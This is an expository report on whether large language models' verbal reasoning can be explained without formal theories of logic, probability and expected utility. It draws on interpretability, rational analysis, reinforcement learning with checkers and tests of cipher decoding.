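# Whether large language models' verbal reasoning can be explained without formal theories of rationality

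## The question and the ideas it depends on

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Such programs answer questions, write software and prove theorems. Much of that work looks like verbal reasoning, which means drawing conclusions from premises or evidence in ordinary language, either silently or in written steps. Formal theories of rationality, such as logic, probability theory and expected utility theory, are mathematical accounts of how beliefs, inferences or choices ought to fit together. Nobody wrote these theories into language models as rules to follow, which raises the question of whether we need them to explain what the models do.

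If someone tells a model that it is raining and that the ground gets wet when it rains, then asks whether the ground is wet, the model answers yes. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) opens with this inference, which logicians call modus ponens. The researchers gave models twenty problems in each of ten forms, including this one. Four of the models were "reasoning models", which have had extra training in working through a problem before answering. These scored almost perfectly on the forms where textbook logic and everyday judgement agree. People who ask for an explanation of the model's correct answer about the rain can mean several different things.

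### Four demands on an explanation

Some people want to know the **origin** of the ability, meaning what text and training turned a network of random numbers into a program that outputs "yes" here. Others want to know the **mechanism**, the process that runs between the question and the answer. The program might contain something that corresponds to the conditional and apply it, or it might output "yes" just because it associates rain with wet ground.

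**Prediction** is a separate demand. It requires saying whether the model will still be right if nonsense words replace "rain" and "wet", or if the form of the argument changes. In one form that Ozeki and colleagues tested, the premise is that two and two do not make five, and the conclusion is that if they do make five, a blue car is parked outside. The inference is valid in standard logic, but most people reject it. The reasoning models almost always accepted it, which nobody could have predicted from their success with the rain argument.

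The fourth demand is **evaluation**, or judging whether the reasoning is good. "Yes" is a good answer about the wet ground by any ordinary standard, but the blue car example is harder to judge. Ozeki and colleagues score acceptance as a departure from everyday reasoning, but a logic teacher would mark it correct.

Separating demands in this way has a precedent in biology. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about animal behaviour: what it is for, how it evolved, what mechanism causes it and how it develops in the individual. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adapts them to AI, replacing development with engineering methods and evolution with commercial or scientific incentives. Tinbergen did not need to ask about correctness, but this report adds evaluation to the list because an inference, unlike a gull's peck, can be invalid.

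Disputes about language models often confuse these demands. "It learned that from text" is a claim about origin, and "it is applying modus ponens" is a claim about mechanism. Both could be true of the rain answer, because two positions conflict only where their answers to the same demand are incompatible.

### How a language model produces an answer

Before the model processes a text, software cuts it into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments with no meaning of their own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers in a design called the transformer.

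In each layer, an attention step first moves information from earlier tokens into the vectors of later ones. For example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. A feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one of these tokens and adds it to the text, and the computation runs again. In the rain example, "yes" gets most of the probability.

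The numbers that govern these steps, called weights, come from training. The network predicts the next token in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it does not depend on whether the passage is true or its reasoning valid. The penalty is about 0.69 for a correct token given a probability of 0.5, and about 0.11 for one given 0.9.

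Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of instructions and good responses, and adjust it towards answers that human raters prefer. They also train reasoning models on long worked solutions. This later training matters to any account of where a model's reasoning comes from. Ozeki and colleagues compared models that share a base model but differ in later training, and the versions without reasoning training often came closer to everyday judgement when prompted to work in steps.

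Those steps are a chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. Each token becomes input for the next one, so a written step can affect what follows. The prompt can also include solved examples, and a model often does better on a new problem after a few of them, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing role for such learning, which happens when someone queries the model, after a long period in which the field concentrated on training.

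Whether any of this should be called "reasoning" is disputed. In *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, Højer (2025) treats a model as a function from a context to a probability distribution over next tokens, and argues that its apparent logic consists of regularities learned from data, with no guarantee of consistency. Højer prefers to call it inference, because common definitions of reasoning require thinking "in a logical manner". The definition of verbal reasoning above is less strict. It requires conclusions drawn from premises but doesn't specify the process, so that the choice of words alone doesn't settle the question.

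### Validity, probability and expected utility

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a valid argument as one whose form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. For example, there are four combinations of rain or no rain with wet or dry ground. The premise "it is raining" rules out the two without rain, and "if it rains, the ground gets wet" rules out rain with dry ground. The ground is wet in the only combination left, so the argument that the ground is wet is valid. If the premises are instead "the ground is wet" and the same rule about rain, two combinations are left. The argument that it is raining is then invalid, because in one of them the ground is wet without rain, perhaps from a sprinkler.

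Validity does not require true premises. If all toasters were made of gold and everything made of gold were a time-travel device, then all toasters would be time-travel devices, so the argument is valid even though its premises are false. A sound argument is valid and also has true premises. The conditional about the blue car is true for a more technical reason. Classical logic counts "if A then B" as false only when A is true and B is false. Since 2 + 2 does not equal 5, the conditional is true regardless of what is parked outside.

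Wet ground is evidence of rain, though not proof, and probability theory can measure how strong that evidence is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* starts from credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. If exactly one of several possibilities must be true, a person's credences in them should sum to 1. When the person learns something new, they should lower their credence in any possibility it rules out to 0 and scale up the rest in proportion.

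Suppose someone's credence in rain is 0.2, rain always wets the ground, and on a dry day there is a 0.25 chance that a sprinkler has wetted it. That gives 0.2 to rain with wet ground, 0.2 to no rain with wet ground, and 0.6 to no rain with dry ground. The person looks out and sees wet ground. The 0.6 goes to zero, the other two scale up equally, and the credence in rain is now 0.5. Bayes' rule gives the same result in one line:

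P(rain | wet) = P(wet | rain) × P(rain) / P(wet) = 1 × 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5

Someone who started with a credence of 0.6 in rain would end up at about 0.86 on the same evidence, and would have followed the rule equally well. Bayesians disagree about whether rationality restricts starting credences beyond requiring them to be consistent with one another. This makes testing awkward, because a surprising conclusion may come from bad updating or from an unusual starting credence.

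Expected utility theory covers choices. Each outcome gets a utility, a number for how much the chooser prefers it, and the expected utility of an act is the average of those numbers weighted by probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(outcome given A) × U(outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk when the probability of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5 in any weather, getting wet has a utility of 0, and walking dry with free hands has a utility of 10. The walker should take the umbrella, because taking it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of preference is the same, but the walker should leave the umbrella, because leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking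 it has 4. The right choice therefore depends on how strong the preferences are as well as on their order.

### A Dutch book against incoherent credences

One old argument that credences should obey the probability rules uses betting. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, and considers $100 times the credence a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the outcome occurs. A bookmaker sells that person one ticket on rain and one on no rain.

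| | It rains | It does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $70 for "win $100 if it rains" | +$30 | −$70 |
| Pay $50 for "win $100 if it does not rain" | −$50 | +$50 |
| Net result | −$20 | −$20 |

The buyer has paid $120 for a certain $100. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each fair by the person's own credences, that together guarantee a loss. If the two credences had summed to less than 1, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets instead of selling them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general theorem that betting prices which break the probability axioms always allow a Dutch book. It also gives the converse, that prices which obey the axioms never allow one, given suitable limits on the bets. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used the word "coherent" for credences that don't allow a Dutch book. The size of the guaranteed loss can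 also measure how incoherent a person's credences are.

There are good objections. The person can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. A generous bookmaker could reverse both bets and give the person a sure gain of $20. A language model with no money would lose nothing from the bets.

Another argument is based on accuracy instead of bets. The error of a credence is its squared distance from the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain have a total error of 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it doesn't. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 have total errors of 0.32 and 0.72. The second pair, which is coherent, is closer to the truth whether or not it rains, so even someone who never gambles has a reason to prefer it.

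### Norms and descriptions

Both arguments concern how credences ought to be. A normative theory specifies how one ought to reason, while a descriptive theory describes how a particular reasoner does reason, including its mistakes. The same mathematics can be used for either. Classical economists often used expected utility theory to describe people's choices, or to predict them without making any claim about people's thinking. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people's choices often differ from the theory's predictions. This is evidence against the theory as a description, but it doesn't settle whether people ought to follow it.

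Finding that a language model's stated probabilities are incoherent would be evidence against the claim that the model works by exact probabilistic calculation. It would not refute probability theory as a standard for evaluating those probabilities, and a rough version of the theory might still predict most of the model's answers.

### Marr's levels and the two kinds of evidence

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed studying any system that processes information at three levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to language models. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves and the ideal solution to it. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures that approximate that solution. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry them out. For bird flight, the three levels correspond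 to aerodynamics, the patterns of flapping and soaring, and the muscles, bones and feathers.

The computational-level description of the rain answer is less obvious. The problem might be "say what follows from the premises", with logic as the ideal solution, or "predict the next token", with a probability distribution over text as the ideal solution. Rational analysis predicts behaviour from the problem and its best solution, so researchers who use it have to choose which problem to analyse.

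The lower levels are harder to explain than they look, even though engineers know every multiplication a model performs. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that a complete mathematical description of the network would not, on its own, explain its behaviour in a specific context. A mechanistic explanation has to identify parts and show how their organisation and causal interactions produce the behaviour.

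Behavioural tests, in which a researcher varies the input and records the output, are one source of evidence. They are often the only tests outsiders can run on a company's closed model. To test coherence, for instance, Ku and colleagues add the probabilities a model gives to an event and to its negation, then subtract 1. The result should be 0, but for the bettor above it is 0.2. *Position* (2026) argues that nobody can fully understand a complex system, animal or machine, without studying its behaviour directly. It also cites the psychologist Lloyd Morgan's caution against crediting higher mental faculties with anything that lower ones could explain. That caution applies to a correct "yes" about wet ground, which a simpler process might explain.

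Many procedures can produce the same answers, so success on a test doesn't show which one a model used. Failures are more informative. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that edge cases and patterns of failure can point to particular algorithms. If accuracy on the rain problem fell sharply when nonsense words replaced the familiar ones, simple association would look like a better explanation.

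The other source is interpretability, the study of a network's internal activity. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some variable from that activity. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe that used the activity in the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to tell true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. They conclude that the model determines the truth of a statement by its middle layers. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a probe shows only that a classifier can find the information in the activity, and the model's later layers may never use it.

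Interventions test whether a model uses a piece of information. In activation patching, a researcher records the activity at one place in the network during one run, inserts it into another run, and checks whether the output changes. For example, a researcher could record activity from a run with the premise "it is raining", insert it into a run with "it is not raining", and see whether the answer about the ground switches to "yes". If it does, that part of the network carries the premise to the answer. A circuit is a set of components that interventions show to perform a particular computation. Keller and Eisenmann report a two-step example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then got from Texas to Austin. They add that the method works only for some prompts, because researchers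 cannot interpret all of the internal patterns.

If researchers found a complete circuit for the rain problem that applied modus ponens, they would know how the model reaches "yes". They would still need a standard for what follows from what before they could call the answer correct. Logic and everyday judgement do not always supply the same standard, as the blue car example shows.

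## The view that training explains the ability and no theory of rationality is needed

On one view, the network's design and its training on text explain why the model outputs "yes" in the rain example, and a theory of correct inference would add nothing to that explanation. The strongest case for this view combines arguments made for different purposes, some of them about brains or engineering rather than language models.

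### General methods and built-in knowledge

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) reviewed seventy years of AI research and found the same pattern in several fields. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helped at first. Progress then levelled off, and a program with less built-in knowledge and more computation overtook theirs.

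The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on deep search through possible moves. Many researchers had tried to encode how people understand chess, and they complained that people did not play by brute force. About twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical ones. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex", and that researchers should build in only general methods of search and learning. Language models look like another example, since they reason about a wide range of subjects without having been given rules for doing so.

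This history is good evidence about how to build a reasoner, but weaker evidence about how to explain one. A program might learn arithmetic best by discovering it for itself, and arithmetic could still be the right description of what it discovered. Some of the winning methods also applied formal theory. The statistical speech programs that beat those built on knowledge about speech used hidden Markov models, which treat sounds as evidence about a sequence of unobserved states and use probability theory to infer those states.

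Sutton himself isn't sure that language models are an example of his lesson. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the question in September 2025 (*Richard Sutton*), Sutton replied that the models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If he is right about the human knowledge, the models' success doesn't show that reasoning can arise without human contribution, because the training text is full of human reasoning.

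### A short recipe and a long result

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that the training recipe may be the only short description of a network available. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students can understand every line. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can use them to explain how it tells a cat from a dog.

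Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows just three rules never loses. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well. Any short list leaves out a huge number of further rules that would improve play, so a player who relied on one would play badly.

Lillicrap and Kording think that networks with broad abilities resemble Go, because the world is full of arbitrary detail. An adult knows that balloons can be rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. No principle generates these facts, so a network has to store them. The training recipe can leave them out and specify the data instead. Its other parts are an architecture, a loss function (the penalty that training reduces), a learning rule and an optimisation method, all of which fit into a few equations.

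Nobody can track every atom in a gas, but physicists can predict its behaviour well from its temperature and pressure. Many neuroscientists hope for a similar middle level of description for the brain. Lillicrap and Kording object that atoms in a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life.

The argument from stored detail does not show that a model's reasoning lacks a short description. A phone that contains a calculator and a huge address book can't be described briefly as a whole, because of the addresses, but the calculator can. A language model could likewise store millions of arbitrary facts and apply one compact procedure for conditionals to all of them. Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may eventually find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. Interpretability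 researchers have since described some small pieces, such as how a model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Other findings count against a compact description. In arithmetic, for instance, researchers have found models relying on many narrow heuristics instead of one general method.

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, argue that a network can behave as if it had learned a rule when it has only learned to fill in gaps between examples. They trained a small network, with about 180,600 weights, on 10,000 points from a sine wave, a curve that repeats forever. The training points had x values between −5 and 5, and they tested the network on new points between −15 and 15. Inside the training range (interpolation), the network did as well as the sine formula, which has only one adjustable number, but its predictions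 outside that range (extrapolation) were poor.

The researchers then replaced the sine wave with a curve that had the same shape between −5 and 5 but wandered randomly elsewhere. They trained the same network on 30,000 points from the whole range, and it predicted new points accurately throughout. The sine formula would have failed on most of them. Hasson and colleagues think real life is more like the wandering curve. With enough varied examples, almost any new case falls between old ones, and a network can predict it without a rule. One of their examples is GPT-2, an early language model with over 1.5 billion weights, trained on 8 million documents.

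They also cite an experiment with labelled images. A network trained on correct labels could label new images. When researchers shuffled the labels at random, the same kind of network memorised nearly the whole training set but labelled new images no better than chance. The architecture and learning rule were the same, so the difference came from the data. This is good evidence that any explanation of where an ability comes from must include the structure of the training data.

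Such an account is easy to give for the rain answer, because text contains many conditionals followed by their consequences, and a new one about rain is close to those. The account also predicts that the model will fail on cases far from its training data. Anyone can see where the training data stop in the sine wave example, but when a model is trained on much of the internet, nobody can tell in advance whether an argument in nonsense words or the conditional about the blue car is close to the data.

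Hasson and colleagues accept a similar limit in the theory of evolution, which is their model for how networks learn. A few processes explain how species arose, but biologists cannot use them to predict the tree of life a million years from now. Evolution is still an excellent explanation of origins, but someone who asks whether a model will make a mistake in an unfamiliar legal argument wants a prediction. The training recipe provides an answer only in the sense that anyone could train the model and check. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024) points out in *Language and Thought* that in practice the only way to find out how such a system will work is to build it.

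### What language contributes

Rothschild asks why training on text worked so well. He argues that only AI systems with extensive language training can reason across many subjects, for example by combining physics with people's motives in a single inference. Systems that learned from images or games alone became very good at narrow tasks.

His explanation is that language compresses information. The message "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits to store. A 15-second, low-quality video of the theft takes about 12 million, and much of that records details the owner may not care about. A system that predicts the next word also has far fewer options than one that predicts the next frame of a video. In the rain problem, people had already picked out rain and wet ground as things worth naming before training began, and they had the word "if" to connect them.

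Compression alone isn't enough for good reasoning. Chess notation is very compact but can describe only chess, whereas language can describe almost anything. Even language isn't enough, as one of Rothschild's own examples shows. He imagines a fluent idiot that, when asked why American states have different birds as mascots, replies that birds build nests in many states. The reply is grammatical and roughly on topic, but useless. This system and a good language model both use language, so language cannot explain the difference between them.

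Rothschild also says what would refute his view, for example a video generator, trained without language, whose continuations showed strong reasoning about causes, agents and numbers, or a program that could learn unfamiliar games as quickly as people do. In a note from May 2026, he adds that reasoning models support his conclusions, which makes sense if they improve by writing more language before they answer.

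If he is right, formal theories may still be needed. Words like "if", "all" and "not" let people draw reliable conclusions from sentences on any subject, and logicians study how. An explanation that attributes a model's reasoning to language will probably need some theory of these words.

### Whether intelligence resembles momentum or fitness

Another argument concerns what kind of thing intelligence is. In 2018 an AI safety researcher who doubted the value of formal theories compared momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, so a 2-kilogram ball moving at 3 metres per second has a momentum of 6 kilogram-metres per second, whatever it is made of. Fitness is as important to biology as momentum is to physics, but no biologist can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits, because it depends on nearly everything about the organism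 and its environment.

The researcher suspected that intelligence is more like fitness. Human thinking and neural networks are both messy, so there may be no ideal decision theory for them to approximate and no single correct credence for each body of evidence. He was explaining this intuition more than defending it, and he conceded that human intelligence works in many situations for which it did not evolve, which suggests that it has some general structure.

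The comparison with fitness is a weaker objection to formal theories than it might seem, because biologists use mathematics to reason about fitness. Suppose half of a population carries a gene variant and passes it to all of its offspring, and carriers have 1.1 offspring for every 1 that the others have. The variant's share of the next generation is 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.5), or about 52%. This formula shows how the carriers' advantage changes the variant's share, but it doesn't explain why they have that advantage. Bayes' rule has the same form, with credences instead of shares of a population, and it doesn't explain where the starting credences come from either. Intelligence could therefore be like fitness, and a formal theory could still describe an important part of it.

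Another participant in this debate used language models as evidence. In a language model, a single network holds both the decision process and the knowledge of the world. The model learns the concepts of a hypothesis and a cause in the same way that it learns about balloons, and nobody can extract the part that reasons. Earlier theorists had often assumed that an advanced AI would have a separate decision process, which an engineer could in principle connect to different knowledge. They expected this process to be much simpler than the knowledge, and to approach an ideal decision theory as systems became more powerful.

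This is a good reply to the comparison with a phone, whose calculator can be separated from its address book. However, it shows only that nobody designed the parts of a language model to be separate and that nobody has separated them since. A logician's knowledge of logic is also stored somewhere among the neurons that store everything else. Whether trained networks contain a compact reasoning procedure is an empirical question, although some theorists hope to prove that any sufficiently competent system must have certain structures.

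The researcher who made the comparison with fitness now endorses something very close to the view he once criticised. He thinks intelligent agency is a rich field of study, with game theory as a central example. The comparison's best-known advocate therefore no longer draws the original conclusion from it, although his change of mind doesn't refute the comparison.

### Imitation and a new theorem

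Other writers deny that language models reason at all. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, discuss abduction, or inference from an effect to a likely cause, such as seeing a wet lawn and concluding that it rained. If a user asks why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model may suggest a weak battery or thick oil and then choose the battery as more likely. A mechanic might reach the same answer by thinking about batteries, but according to Floridi and colleagues, the model reaches it by generating probable text in the pattern of the many similar explanations people have written. They write that the model "proves nothing" and does not follow rules of inference.

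Proponents of this view consider the objection that models sometimes do better than people on reasoning tests. They reply that such a model resembles a student who has seen many worked solutions and can match a new problem to one of them. They add that if the problem has a twist unlike any training example, people can adapt but the model may fail.

Højer makes a similar view more exact. On his definition, a model respects modus ponens if, after the premises, it always gives the right conclusion a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is small. Its probabilities should also barely change when someone rewrites the premises without changing their logic. Training on text doesn't force δ to be zero, and even small errors matter in long arguments. If a model has a 0.99 chance of getting each step right, and the errors are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of getting 100 steps right.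 Højer needs a rule of logic to define δ, so the claim that models merely imitate reasoning still uses a formal theory to specify what they lack.

A well-known open problem is a good test of the claim about twists, because no training text contains its solution. In September 2025 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI could help a researcher get unstuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper (quoted in Willison 2025). In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. PSI's research system had found the proof by running an unreleased Anthropic model.

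The conjecture is about polynomials whose inputs are bits, each 0 or 1, and whose value always stays between 0 and 1. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The influence of a bit is the squared change in f when you flip that bit, averaged over all possible inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is only 0.01. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if the polynomial varies enough and each of its terms multiplies only a few bits together, some bit must have a sizeable influence, regardless of the total number of bits.

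They had already worked out what would follow for quantum computing. An ordinary computer could imitate a quantum computer on most random inputs by reading one influential bit after another until the remaining bits hardly mattered. A quantum computer therefore could not answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

PSI's system had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of its run. The proof passed a check by Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. When Aaronson wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he had not yet understood the proof, but he believed it because Lean had verified it and human experts had gone through it and understood it. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August told PSI that the proof brings several lines of work together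 "in a rather magical way".

The claim that "it proves nothing" is hard to maintain after this proof. The proof builds on ideas from Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others, but mathematicians also build on one another's ideas. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) describes two more proofs, which Anthropic and OpenAI released on the same day later that month. Both prove VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about the difficulty of certain algebraic calculations.

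A defender of the deflationary view could answer that the model only guessed and that Lean did the reasoning. Floridi and colleagues similarly suggest that models generate hypotheses and need something else to test them. Aaronson also doesn't know how much PSI's surrounding software contributed. But a proof checker like Lean can only accept or reject what it receives, and almost no strings of text are valid proofs, so the system must have produced valid steps often enough for its search to succeed within three days.

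The theorem does not refute the whole deflationary account. Floridi and colleagues describe the process inside a model as sampling from a probability distribution over tokens, and this may accurately describe the model that PSI used. A series of sampled tokens can also be a valid proof, just as a series of firing neurons can be a mathematician's valid argument. The theorem is evidence against what Floridi and colleagues expected such a process to achieve, but it does not show what happens inside the network. Their paper also covers only the mainstream models of 2025.

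Formal standards are especially useful for judging proofs that people can't follow. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood hardly any of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for much of her career, but she couldn't read the paper without help from AI and found many of its citations irrelevant. A reader judging by the usual signs of careful mathematics might have rejected it, but it had a Lean certificate, which some of the other results lacked.

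### Training with a checker

Floridi and colleagues write that successive GPT models added nothing extraordinary apart from scale and a broader range of training data. This overlooks a change in how developers train models to reason. Besides training on text, they now use reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through trial and reward, on problems whose answers a computer can check. The field's name for this is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A simple version works like this:

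1. Developers start with a model that has already learned from text, often including many worked solutions.
2. They give it a problem with a checkable answer, such as an equation with a known solution, a programming task with tests, or a theorem stated in Lean.
3. The model writes several attempts. These differ because the choice of each token is partly random.
4. A checking program gives each attempt a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
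5. An algorithm adjusts the weights so that attempts with above-average rewards become more probable and the others less probable. The process then repeats with other problems.

In symbols, if attempt i gets reward rᵢ and the average reward is r̄, then:

change in weights ∝ Σ (rᵢ − r̄) × ∇ log P(attempt i)

The last term is the direction to move the weights to make that attempt more probable. Suppose two out of eight attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets a push of +0.75 and each wrong one a push of −0.25. If all eight are wrong, every push is zero and the model learns nothing. The model must already solve a problem occasionally before this method can help, and that initial ability comes from its earlier training, mostly on text.

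The choice of checker also matters. A program that checks only the final number gives full reward to a bad argument that happens to reach the correct one. Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step, so it rewards only valid proofs.

Højer notes that the researchers who published the technical details of this kind of training also claimed that reasoning emerges from it spontaneously. The claim is fair in that nobody has to write out steps for the model to copy during this stage. But the reasoning does not emerge from text alone, since text prediction trains a model on good and bad reasoning alike. A proof checker applies the rules of a formal logic, and its verdicts change the model's weights. People have therefore put those rules into the program that trains the network, though not into the network itself.

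Lillicrap and Kording's position can accommodate this because their recipe already includes the objective. But when a model is trained with a proof checker, the objective contains a formal theory, so a description of the recipe that omits the theory is incomplete. Such training also answers part of Sutton's complaint about language models. He told Patel that they have no goal and no ground truth to determine the right thing to say, but he made an exception for mathematics, where a model can have the goal of finding a proof.

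The standard that developers choose could affect how a model reasons elsewhere. A checker based on classical logic would reward a model for accepting the conditional about the blue car, while one based on everyday judgement would penalise it. The reasoning models in Ozeki and colleagues' tests may have accepted it because they were trained with formal checkers, but those models differ from others in more than one way, so the result doesn't establish the cause.

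Rewards from a checker don't show how a model reasons either. Training strengthens whatever computation led to the correct answers, which could be a general procedure for valid inference or a large collection of shortcuts that pass the check. If a model was trained with the proof checker Lean, we know what standard its proofs had to meet, but not whether it will reason as carefully about a contract or a medical diagnosis, where no program can check every step.

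## The view that formal theories describe the problem a model solves

Knowing what training rewarded can be enough to predict some of a model's mistakes, though it doesn't tell us how carefully the model will read a contract. Several cognitive scientists make such predictions by treating the training objective as a problem. They use probability theory to work out the ideal solution and expect the model to behave roughly like it. On their view, formal theories of rationality help explain a model's reasoning because they describe the problem it solves, even if nothing inside the network resembles those theories.

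### Rational analysis

The psychologist John Anderson developed this method, rational analysis, to study people. A researcher specifies what a mental process is for and what environment it works in, and assumes as little as possible about limits on computation. The researcher then derives the best behaviour under those conditions and compares it with data. If the two don't match, the researcher revises the description of the problem and tries again.

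Researchers have to partly guess at people's goals, but engineers wrote down a language model's goal as its training objective, as Ku and colleagues point out. The goal is therefore one of the few things about the model that anyone understands well. The goal is to predict the next token, the environment is internet text, and the limits are those of a transformer.

Departures from the ideal solution are also useful, because they can point to something about the mechanism. Marr used a cash register to illustrate computational-level description. Shoppers expect the same total whatever order the items are rung up in, and arithmetic guarantees this. If a register charged more when the bread was rung up before the apples, arithmetic could not explain the difference, and an engineer would look for a fault in the mechanism.

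Ku and colleagues give a similar example from models that process images as well as text. When such a model describes several objects, it sometimes combines the features of two of them, reporting a red circle when the picture contains a red square and a blue circle. These errors become more common when more of the objects share features. An ideal observer would not make them, and the pattern of errors suggests that the model processes the objects in parallel and that the objects' features interfere with each other. GPT-4's incoherent probability judgements might offer similar clues. Ku and colleagues warn, however, that a failure may come from the wording of a question rather than a lack of ability.

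### Predicting mistakes from the training objective

In *Embers of autoregression* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues apply the method to text prediction, which researchers also call autoregression. They start from the fact that a language model looks for a probable output given an input. Bayes' rule splits that probability into two parts:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The last term, the prior, measures how common the output is in text generally. The term before it, the likelihood, measures how well the output fits this input.

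One of their tasks is decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. People in online forums often use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers. Only one message fits a given ciphertext, so the likelihood should be zero for every other message and the prior should make no difference. But a network's estimates are never perfect. If it gives wrong messages a likelihood slightly above zero, a very common wrong message can come out as more probable than the right one.

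GPT-4 made this kind of mistake. The hidden sentence said that some names "were chanted for security reasons", and the model decoded "chanted" as "changed". In rot-13 the two words are "punagrq" and "punatrq", which differ by one letter. As an invented example, suppose "changed" is 100 times as probable as "chanted" in that sentence, and the network's likelihoods are 0.9 for the right word and 0.05 for the wrong one. The scores are then 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for "chanted" and 0.05 × 100 = 5 for "changed", so the wrong word gets about 85% of the probability.

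McCoy and colleagues tested five models on eleven tasks. To vary the probability of the answer, they took sentences from a news service, replaced some words with unlikely ones, and then shuffled the words to make the least probable versions. They also compared common tasks with rare ones of equal difficulty, such as writing Pig Latin in its usual form and in an unusual one. GPT-4, in a version from June 2023, gave these results:

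| Task | Probable answer or common task | Improbable answer or rare task |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the items in a list | 97% (answer is 30) | 17% (answer is 29) |
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Moving "a", "an" and "the" before the preceding word | 83% | 2% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common shifts in web text, and fewer than 3% with any other shift. A person who can undo a shift of 13 could undo a shift of 12 by the same method. When GPT-4 couldn't decode a message, it sometimes produced a famous quotation. Given a message with a shift of 10, it answered with the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. This fits the derivation, in which the answer depends almost entirely on the prior when the likelihood carries almost no information.

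### Later models

These results come from older models, and later training added rewards for correct answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its accuracy on ciphers still depended on how probable the answer was, ranging from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

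The difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, but came back when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, o1 sorted ordinary lists equally well into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order, but did better at alphabetical order, the more common task, when every word began with "i". It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but needed far more tokens for the second letters, which people rarely use.

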